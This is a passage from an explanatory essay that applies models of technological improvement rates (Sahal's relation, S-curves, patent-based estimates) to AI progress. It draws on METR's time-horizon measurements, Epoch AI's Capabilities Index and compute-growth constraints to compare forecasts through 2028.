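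Real designs are less uniform, because some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can improve a component directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest route determines how fast it improves. The component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually limits the whole product. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components in which improving the most difficult one meant changing at least four components at once, and improving the next most difficult meant changing at least two. While components that need two changes make up most of the cost, each halving of the cost takes about four times as many attempts as the one before. Once the most difficult component makes up most of the cost, each halving takes sixteen times as many.

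Returns to effort can therefore fall as a technology ages even if nature sets no minimum cost, since any cost in this model can fall towards zero. A single bottleneck also makes progress uneven, with long waits between large drops in cost, similar to the jumps that Sood and colleagues found in real products. If several components are equally difficult, progress is steadier because their fluctuations partly cancel out.

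McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers learn from earlier attempts, so they should do better than random search. Engineers can also redesign a product so that its parts interact less, which would raise an old technology's improvement rate. The model is testable in principle, because companies already make charts of which parts affect which, but γ and the number of attempts are hard to measure.

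### Steady progress from growing effort

The link between effort and time doesn't depend on the details of either model. Suppose performance is proportional to cumulative effort E raised to a power w, and E grows at a constant rate g:

Q = a · E^w

E = E0 · exp(gt)

Taking logarithms and substituting the second formula into the first gives

ln Q = ln a + w · ln E0 + wgt

This is a straight line over time with slope

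k = wg

Lafond and colleagues credit Sahal with first pointing out this connection in 1979. The connection explains why Wright's and Moore's laws match in the solar panel data.

If w is 0.6 and g is 0.5, k is 30% and performance doubles every 2.3 years, but each doubling takes 3.2 times as much effort as the one before. The same data would give a flattening curve when plotted against effort, as in Foster, and a straight line on Magee's logarithmic plot against time.

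The algebra also works in reverse. If performance and effort both grow exponentially for unrelated reasons, performance will be a power of effort, with w equal to k/g. A good fit between the two is a common argument for the importance of effort, but it doesn't show that effort caused the improvement. A researcher could also get a good fit by plotting the cost of solar panels against cumulative sales of some other fast-growing product.

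### When effort stops growing

Another way to write k is as w times this year's effort divided by all the effort so far. If yearly effort stops growing, that fraction falls, because the total keeps rising. At the moment effort levels off, people are adding gE0 a year to a total of E0. After s more years the total is E0(1 + gs), so

k = wg / (1 + gs)

The table uses w = 0.6 and g = 0.5 again. Its last column shows performance if effort had kept growing.

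| Years since effort levelled off | Cumulative effort | k | Performance | Performance with growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 10% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 5% | 2.9 | 20 |

The rate falls by two-thirds in four years, although nobody has cut spending and the technology is far from a physical limit. If people halved their yearly effort, k would drop immediately from 30% to 15% and keep falling. If effort kept growing, but by only 10% a year, k would eventually settle at 6%.

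The faster effort has been growing, the sooner progress slows once effort levels off. If effort had been growing at a rate g per year, the improvement rate halves 1/g years after the levelling off, which is two years when g is 0.5 and twenty when it is 0.05. For solar panels, whose cumulative production grew by about 32% a year, the halving would take about three years. Technologies that depend on rapidly growing investment are therefore more exposed to a levelling off than those with slow, steady funding. This matters for AI because the computing power used to develop it has grown so quickly.

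A technology that receives the same effort every year from the start will improve more slowly as it ages. Its cumulative effort is proportional to its age, so k equals w divided by its age in years. If w is 0.6, the technology improves by 6% a year at age ten and 3% a year at age twenty. It slows like Foster's mature technology, but it has no ceiling, and more research would speed it up again.

Researchers can distinguish a slowdown in effort from a physical limit by plotting performance against cumulative effort on logarithmic axes. If only effort has levelled off, the points get closer together but stay on a straight line, whereas near a limit the line bends. The naphthalene process Foster describes is an example of a limit. With w at 0.6, the last 70 of its roughly 170 person-years should have improved performance by more than a third, but the yield hardly rose.

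### Does effort matter, or only time?

If improvement depends on effort rather than only on time, it should slow when effort stops growing. Cases that distinguish the two explanations are hard to find because cumulative effort grows so smoothly. In an industry whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year, a bad year that halves production leaves the total only about 5% lower than expected. Lafond and colleagues show that even if yearly production fluctuates randomly, the cumulative total follows a much smoother path.

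Magee and colleagues tested the effort explanation using patents as the measure of effort. In their 2014 working paper, they found that performance grew exponentially over time even in domains where the number of patents did not. Sahal's relation gave poor estimates of the improvement rate in those domains. The fit to time was good in all 28 domains, but the fit to patents was comparable in fewer than half. In the 2016 article, they report that the fit to patents had an r² below 0.5 in nine domains.

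These results are evidence against patents as an explanation of progress, but they are weaker evidence about effort, because patent counts measure it imperfectly. Companies patent some inventions and keep others secret, and their patenting habits change, as they did for hybrid corn in 2008. A count also gives minor and major patents equal weight. Researchers know the exact date of a new product but can only estimate the effort behind it, so time will tend to fit the data better than effort even if effort is the real cause.

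For integrated circuits, Magee and colleagues also used revenue and production, and found that Sahal's relation held for both. The values of w and g depended on the measure, but k did not. For example, a w of 0.6 with effort growing by 50% a year gives the same k of 30% a year as a w of 1.5 with effort growing by 20%. This makes k a convenient summary of past progress, but a forecast of what happens when effort levels off depends on which kind of effort matters. The rate of improvement would halve in two years if effort had been growing by 50% a year, and in five years if it had been growing by 20%.

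Basnet and Magee also argue that effort within a domain isn't important, because Benson and Magee found no link between a domain's rate and its number of patents. Benson and Magee compare invention to a rising sea that lifts every domain, and attribute differences in rates to the technologies themselves. But the number of patents can't test Sahal's relation, which predicts faster improvement in domains whose effort grows faster, not in those with more effort, if w is similar. A small field whose effort doubles every two years should outpace a huge one whose effort is flat.

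The rising-sea account is also hard to believe in extreme cases. If every engineer left the magnetic tape industry, useful ideas would still appear in other fields, but nobody would put them into tape drives. Effort within a domain must therefore matter at some point, but it is unclear how far it can fall before progress slows.

Technologies can improve without commercial production. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before commercial production began. They attribute the gains to deliberate research that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. Wright's law can't explain this progress, because cumulative commercial production was zero throughout.

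The finding still fits an effort explanation, since research is effort too. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their study shows that research can be enough for improvement, but not how often it is. They say the same methods can also work after production begins, and that researchers still need to measure how much each contributes compared with learning from production.

### More research for the same rate

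*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that steady progress takes growing effort. The paper defines research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by researchers' pay. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for computer chips and about 5% a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms studied. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The main objection, as with the chip figures, is that constant absolute gains, rather than constant percentage growth, would be enough to show that ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might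 be a more accurate title.

Sahal's relation gives constant absolute gains from constant effort when w is 1, but even then k falls. A more serious difficulty for forecasters is that they can't tell from the figures whether the extra researchers were necessary. When growth is steady, measured productivity has to fall exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever the new researchers achieve. Slate Star Codex reports one suggestion from a conference on the paper, that the best researchers would be in a field anyway and the others add little. If so, a field could stop adding researchers and still progress almost as fast.

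The newsletter What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 study by Besiroglu of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, in which research effort grew about tenfold but progress did not speed up. Here too, it is unclear whether the field needed ever more researchers to keep its pace or would have advanced almost as quickly without them.

A better test would be a technology whose research effort stopped growing for decades. Clancy's OECD review, which has the same title as Bloom's paper, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a close example. US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 to 150. The yearly growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%, as the effort explanation predicts. But Clancy warns that the full calculation is less simple, and the answer depends on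 whose research is counted. On the narrower measures that Bloom and colleagues used, crop research grew 6-fold to 24-fold over the period they studied.

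## How fast has AI improved, and has its rate changed with age?

Language models, the part of AI with the best records, have improved faster since 2024 than before, and neither of the two main measures shows a slowdown since then. Whether this means AI has sped up with age depends on which year counts as its start. The records are also short, and they cover years in which companies changed how they build models.

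### Which technology is ageing?

AI has been a research field since the 1950s. Deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from data, became popular around 2012. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, date from about 2018. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024.

| Technology | Approximate start | Age in 2019 | Age in 2024 | Age in 2026 |
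|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | 1956 | 63 | 68 | 70 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Large language models | 2018 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | None | 0 | 2 |

The longest detailed record begins in 2019, and the speedup came in 2024. AI's age at that point depends on the starting date. If AI began in 1956, it sped up at 68, which could be compared to the speedup of magnetic disks in their forties. It could also be seen as a young technology leaving the flat early stretch of Foster's S-curve, if dated from the first large language models. Reasoning models have no earlier rate to compare with, so it is too early to tell whether their rate of improvement has changed with age.

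Magee's definition of a domain favours the later dates. A program that follows rules written by people and a neural network that learns from data may do the same job, but they draw on different bodies of knowledge. Even deep learning is probably too broad to be a single domain, because recognising faces and writing software are different functions. The 1956 date would suit a history of one function, like the history of calculation from pen and paper to electronic computers. Historians of calculation can compare every machine by its speed and cost, but AI has no measure like that, because the early programs couldn't attempt most of the tasks researchers now use as tests.

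### The length of tasks that AI systems complete

METR's record is the longest. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Times of one, two and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours. An AI system then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the system's time horizon. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

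*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a k of about 119%. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either.

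Since 2024, the horizon has grown faster. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. The older set gave 109 days, or tenfold growth a year. Changing the tasks therefore raised the estimated k from 232% to 284%, even though each model's new horizon generally stayed within its old margin of error. About five weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which changed the measurements again.

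METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks. It left out early ones such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because testing them would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. The comparison between early and recent growth therefore relies partly on the older tasks.

The best systems are now nearly too capable for METR's tests to measure. According to Globaia, the horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, about 15 doublings in seven years. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a horizon of several days, METR would need many tasks that take people that long, including some that the system fails. Without them, the measured horizon could stop rising while the systems kept improving, and the chart would show an S-curve caused by the tests.

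METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals whose completion times are recorded start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Their performance is uneven even on tidy tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

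METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of the one for software, and also doubles every seven months, is almost four years behind software. Fields can therefore have different horizons but the same k.

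### An index that combines many tests

The other long record tries to measure ability more broadly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, based its Capabilities Index on nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Few models have scores on all of them, and a test that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It uses models with scores on several tests to place the easy and hard tests on the same scale.

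A smaller index that Epoch AI made from mathematics tests shows how this works. Its formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The computer looks for the values of θ, a and b that best match all the recorded answers. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

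The table shows five models that set records in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, either on the main index or on the part of it that covers reasoning models.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by the scale |
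| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

By early 2024, GPT-4's record had stood for almost a year, and the model that broke it scored only 0.3 points higher. The index then rose by about 10 points in the following seven months. Like the lamps and monitors in Sood and colleagues' data, language models can improve little for a while and then improve sharply, so a flat year is poor evidence that the technology has matured.

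Using an edition of the index that went back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warns that the values from before 2023, which cover much of the slower period, are highly uncertain.

Progress since then has been roughly steady. The index rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The close match is partly luck, because the interval for Claude Fable 5 allows anything from 11 to 19 points a year in the later period. The pace could therefore have risen or fallen by about a quarter without a clear sign in the index.

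The rate may also have changed since then. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated November 2026, estimated that progress at one company, Anthropic, had about doubled. The benchmark evidence used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models, which outsiders can't check. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

### What a point on the index means

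The index has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore not a constant k. Going from 150 to 164 is a rise of 9%, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the same progress would have taken the index from 50 to 64, a rise of 28%. This means the index's percentage growth can't be compared with that of batteries or motors.

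Even the differences between scores depend on the model used to build the scale. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also points out that benchmark makers choose what to test in response to the AI models of the time. A new set of hard questions can separate recent models that older tests would have rated equal.

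Under the formula, the odds of a right answer are exp(a(θ − b)), so if ability rises by the same number of points every year, the odds on any given question grow by the same percentage every year, though that percentage differs between questions. A straight line on such an index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the odds.

A benchmark score is bounded, so it can't be used to tell whether progress is slowing. The formula shows how quickly a score can approach its maximum. Suppose every question on a benchmark has a difficulty of 152, a is 0.3, and ability rises by 14 points a year.

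| Month | Ability | Score | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 4% | 1 to 27 |
| 6 | 148 | 23% | 1 to 3.3 |
| 12 | 155 | 71% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 18 | 162 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 24 | 169 | 99% | 164 to 1 |

The score goes from almost zero to near saturation in 18 months. It gains 48 points in the second half-year and only 4 in the last, so progress appears to surge and then collapse, even though the odds of a correct answer grow about eightfold every six months. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its score would usually climb more gradually.

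Some tests have a floor above 0%, because models can guess, and a ceiling below 100%, because a few questions may be impossible to get fully right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this in one of its indexes by rescaling scores so that the floor counts as 0% and the ceiling as 100%. If guessing earns 25% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

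### A handover between methods?

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, which uses computing power to teach a model to predict text. Reasoning models add much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This change resembles switching to a new read head in a disk drive, and it came at about the time progress sped up.

Epoch AI tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of four records and comparing their forecasts with the results over the next six months. The records were the main index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two straight lines forecast best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times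 as fast as the others.

The trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year on the main index, compared with 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. A new component usually starts out worse than the one it replaces and needs years of funding to catch up. Reasoning models avoided this because developers build them on pretrained models.

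The size of the speedup depends on the shape of the fitted trend. Using a trend with a single bend and no jump, Epoch AI found that the index accelerated by 90% and METR's horizon by 40%, both less than the two- to threefold difference between the separate lines. Epoch AI also says that several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the data don't establish a single growth rate. None of its eight curves levelled off smoothly, and most could only stay straight or steepen. The comparison is therefore good evidence of a speedup but a poor test for a gradual slowdown.

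Part of the acceleration probably began before the handover to reasoning models, unless it was just a rebound from the flat year after GPT-4. The index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the best score rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, not far below the pace of reasoning models. The long-run average for non-reasoning models is only 6 points a year partly because it includes the flat year.

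Pretraining alone had not visibly reached its limit either. GPT-4.5 scored about 2 points above the trend for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data cannot show whether pretraining alone began to stall in 2025.

The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI says these changes overlap but aren't identical, and the trends don't show which mattered most. In an earlier attempt to detect accelerations, Epoch AI noted that real accelerations might be more gradual than its method assumed.

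The speedup may not extend to all of AI. The three records that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward it for correct ones. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Its tests allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

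The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning can be classified in two ways, as can lithography's changes of light source. If the two are successive methods within one domain, that domain's rate of improvement rose when reinforcement learning arrived, so the rate has not been constant over its life. If reasoning models are a separate domain, each domain has a fairly constant rate and the newer one is improving faster. The first classification seems to fit Magee's definition better, since the models do the same jobs with largely the same knowledge. Under either one, the evidence so far doesn't show the rate falling with age.

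### Comparing AI with other technologies

The 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI's time horizon can't be compared fairly with the rates in Magee's 28 domains, the highest of which was 65%, because most of those domains divide performance by price, weight or some other constraint, and the horizon doesn't. METR checks that a system has a large enough budget of text to work with. If newer systems use more computing power per task, part of the growth in the horizon comes from the extra computing power.

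The price of a fixed capability would make a fairer comparison. If the cost of getting a given test score from a model fell from $10 to $1 in a year, performance per dollar would have risen tenfold, a k of 230%. This price can fall for several reasons, including cheaper chips, better software and lower profit margins. Researchers isolate the effect of software by estimating algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If better training methods halve that computing power, efficiency doubles even if chips stay the same.

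Model size gives a rough idea of how fast running costs can fall. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 113.6. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model released nine months later scored 116.3. The computing power needed to run a model of this type is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the newer model needed about a ninth as much to reach a similar score. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, released in March 2025, likewise scored slightly higher than Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from the previous July.

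At the pace of the Llama example, k would be almost 290%, more than four times the highest rate in Magee's domains. But the example is too weak to establish AI's long-run rate. The margins of error for the two Llama scores overlap, and it is easy to find impressive pairs of models in hindsight. Three months after the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, its successor of the same size scored a point lower. The savings may also be largest soon after a capability first appears, before anyone has tried to provide it cheaply. And developers can make a small model stronger by training it on more text, which lowers the cost of running it but not necessarily the cost of training it.

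### What the patents suggest

The survey of 1,757 domains is of little use for estimating how fast modern AI improves. In their paper, Singh and colleagues describe only the 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest domains, none of which is a machine-learning domain. The closest is probably digital watermarking and image analysis, with an estimated improvement rate of 42.1%. Their patent data also end in June 2015, before large language models existed.

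*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) applied the same method to nearly 20,000 AI patents granted up to 2020. It estimated that AI as a whole improves faster than every one of the 30 domains with measured rates except optical transmission. Within AI, its estimates range from 10% a year for connecting brains to computers to 196% for generating natural language, with computer vision at 47%.

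They also found that neural networks and deep learning improve more slowly than the average AI technique, while rule-based machine learning, in which a program finds many local rules in its data, improves fastest, at 92%. They took this as a sign that computing power could become a bottleneck for deep learning. The ranking fits later events badly, since the leading language models use deep neural networks. These include models that generate text, the function with the highest estimate in the study.

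Rezazadegan and colleagues give several reasons why patent-based estimates may be misleading for AI. Patents lag behind a fast-moving field, companies release much of their AI software openly, and nobody patented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Many AI patents also combine AI with another technology, which may be why they are central in the citation network. As in the larger survey, each technique gets a single rate, so the estimates can't show whether deep learning's improvement has sped up or slowed down.

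## What does each pattern predict for AI?

The patterns give very different forecasts for AI, even over two years. In April 2026 the best time horizon was about 17 hours. If it keeps growing at a constant rate, it will reach between 195 and 1,088 hours by April 2028, depending on which measured rate continues. It would stay below 200 hours if progress follows an S-curve with a nearby ceiling, or if computing power stops growing. If AI speeds up its own development, the horizon could exceed 1,088 hours. The 17-hour starting point is rough, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

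### If the rate stays constant

If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, close to METR's seven-month trend since 2019, it doubles about 3.5 times in two years and grows about 11.5-fold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the horizon would double six times in two years and grow 64-fold.

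From 17 hours, the slower trend leads to tasks that take a person 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The faster trend leads to 1,088 hours, or 27 working weeks. METR's January 2026 estimated doubling time of 89 days would give almost 300-fold growth, to about two and a half working years. Magee's work can't help a forecaster choose between these rates, because he measured most of his rates over decades, while AI's record covers seven years and its rate has already changed once in that time.

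Farmer and Lafond's error formula, K²(τ + τ²/m), gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Doubling every 207 days is a rate of 122%, and by their rule that faster technologies are more volatile, the yearly shocks (K) would be about 0.95. With seven past changes (m) and a two-year forecast (τ),

expected squared error = 0.95² × (2 + 4/7) = 2.3

The square root is about 1.5, so the typical error is a factor of 4.6. The forecast of 11.5-fold growth would then have a typical range of 2.5-fold to 53-fold.

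But Farmer and Lafond fitted their formula to costs, not time horizons, and most of their technologies improved much more slowly. In 48 of the 53, cost fell at a continuous rate of 12% a year or less. Even for the fastest, DNA sequencing, the rate was only 84%, which cuts the cost by about 57% a year. METR's record has also stayed closer to its trend than we'd expect with shocks of 0.95. With shocks half that size, the typical error would be a factor of about 2.1.

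### If progress follows an S-curve

On a logistic curve, the improvement rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a forecaster has to assume a ceiling. The table starts from a 17-hour time horizon that currently doubles every four months.

| Ceiling | Horizon after two years | k after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 170 hours (about a working month) | 156 hours | 19% |
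| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 725 hours | 134% |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 1,036 hours | 197% |
| None | 1,088 hours | 208% |

With a ceiling of ten working years, the S-curve forecast is only 5% below the constant-rate forecast. The two therefore differ noticeably over the next two years only if the ceiling is one working year or less. A higher ceiling could still make a large difference in the 2030s.

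Ge and colleagues look for limits in the methods used to build AI. Besides the single S-curve they fitted to METR's data, they built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning. In their fit, the base-model curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. After that, progress levels off unless a breakthrough adds another curve. They note that many researchers thought AI was levelling off before reasoning models brought a second wave of progress.

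As in lithography, the components multiply, so their percentage rates add. If base models contributed 60% a year and reasoning 100%, k would fall from 160% to 100% when base models levelled off, and to zero when reasoning did too. So far there is little sign of the fall to zero. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that METR's updated chart still showed some abilities improving exponentially. Five months is a short test, though, and Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast.

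### What could set a ceiling?

People have proposed training data, electricity, chips, cost and the limits of present methods as ceilings for AI. The first four limit the inputs to progress, not what an AI system can do. A shortage of inputs would slow progress, but a better method could still get more from the same inputs.

Training data is an example, since people have written only so much text for pretraining to use. Researchers can look for methods that learn more from each page, and reinforcement learning can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined data, electricity, chip production and the unavoidable delays inside very large training runs, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest known runs, for xAI's Grok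 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The projected run is 400 times as large, which leaves room for less than four years of fivefold annual growth.

Electricity may be the first resource AI companies run short of. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an Epoch AI projection in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 needs 9 gigawatts, two million chips and $200 billion. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and money but might struggle to get the power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, today's largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt. A power limit would restrict how much computing a company can do each year, but chips could still do more work per watt.

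The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would need to more than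 double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Money is tight even before that point. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the cost of a $1 billion run would grow to about $150 billion in four years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at about nine months, which the largest runs should reach around 2027. Training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and without that growth, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

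The limits of current methods could directly restrict what AI can do. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that models designed new evaluations of AI in METR's November 2026 tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

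Those results show poor performance today, which could mean that the systems have reached a limit or that they have only begun to improve. Researchers need several years of results to tell which. Such a limit would apply to a particular method, as copper's limits apply to copper wire, and another method might exceed it.

### If progress depends on computing power

If AI's rate depends on effort, a shortage of inputs can slow it down without any ceiling on ability. Under Sahal's relation, k is proportional to the growth rate of cumulative effort. Fivefold yearly growth is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 1.61. If yearly training compute then stays flat, k after s years is

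1 / (1 + 1.61s)

of its former value, which is 38% after one year and 24% after two. Epoch AI's margin of error for the growth of training compute, fourfold to sixfold a year, changes these results by only a few percentage points.

The next table applies this to the 17-hour horizon, again starting from a doubling time of four months.

| Yearly training compute | Cumulative compute after two years | k after two years | Horizon after two years |
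|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing fivefold | 25 times | 208% | 1,088 hours |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 10 times | 127% | 342 hours |
| Stays flat | 4.2 times | 49% | 109 hours |

In the middle row, k eventually settles at about 118%, so the horizon would again double every seven months. But training compute is only one possible measure of effort. If the effort that matters had grown 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, k would be at 52% of its old value one year after effort levelled off, not 38%.

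Spending on computing is still growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But not all of this goes into making better models, because customers use the same chips. Epoch AI finds that their demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on a similar relation. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve as companies run more experiments, which also takes compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

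They then used OpenAI's own spending plans, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% rate seven years later than the simple trend implies. These dates already look late, because AI's time horizon was 17 hours in April 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach a working month by early 2028, before the planned slowdown would have much effect.

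Their shortcut formula also overstates how much a flat compute budget would slow progress. It ties progress to this year's growth in compute, so it implies that the horizon would stop growing if compute did. In their full equations, researchers who run the same number of experiments every year keep improving the algorithms, but more and more slowly, much as in Sahal's relation.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of the language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute (r² = 0.91), though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the link between compute and ability when algorithms stay the same. The comparison can't show whether better algorithms depend on compute or on researchers, and the model's assumption about that matters most if AI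 starts to do the research.

### When AI does the research

Neither Foster's S-curve nor Magee's constant rate allows for a technology that speeds up its own improvement. Suppose AI makes research faster, so that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite. That can't happen, so something would have to interrupt the process, but a forecaster couldn't tell from the curve when.

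Faster research leads to acceleration only if it outpaces the growing difficulty of the work. If the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, AI has to more than double the speed of research for that doubling to take less time. The need to run experiments may also slow research. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make no difference. They also sketch a version in which research labour counts, where rapid growth in AI labour could offset slower growth in compute.

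The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this estimate very uncertain.

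METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think any of them could explain why it lasted. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A person who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

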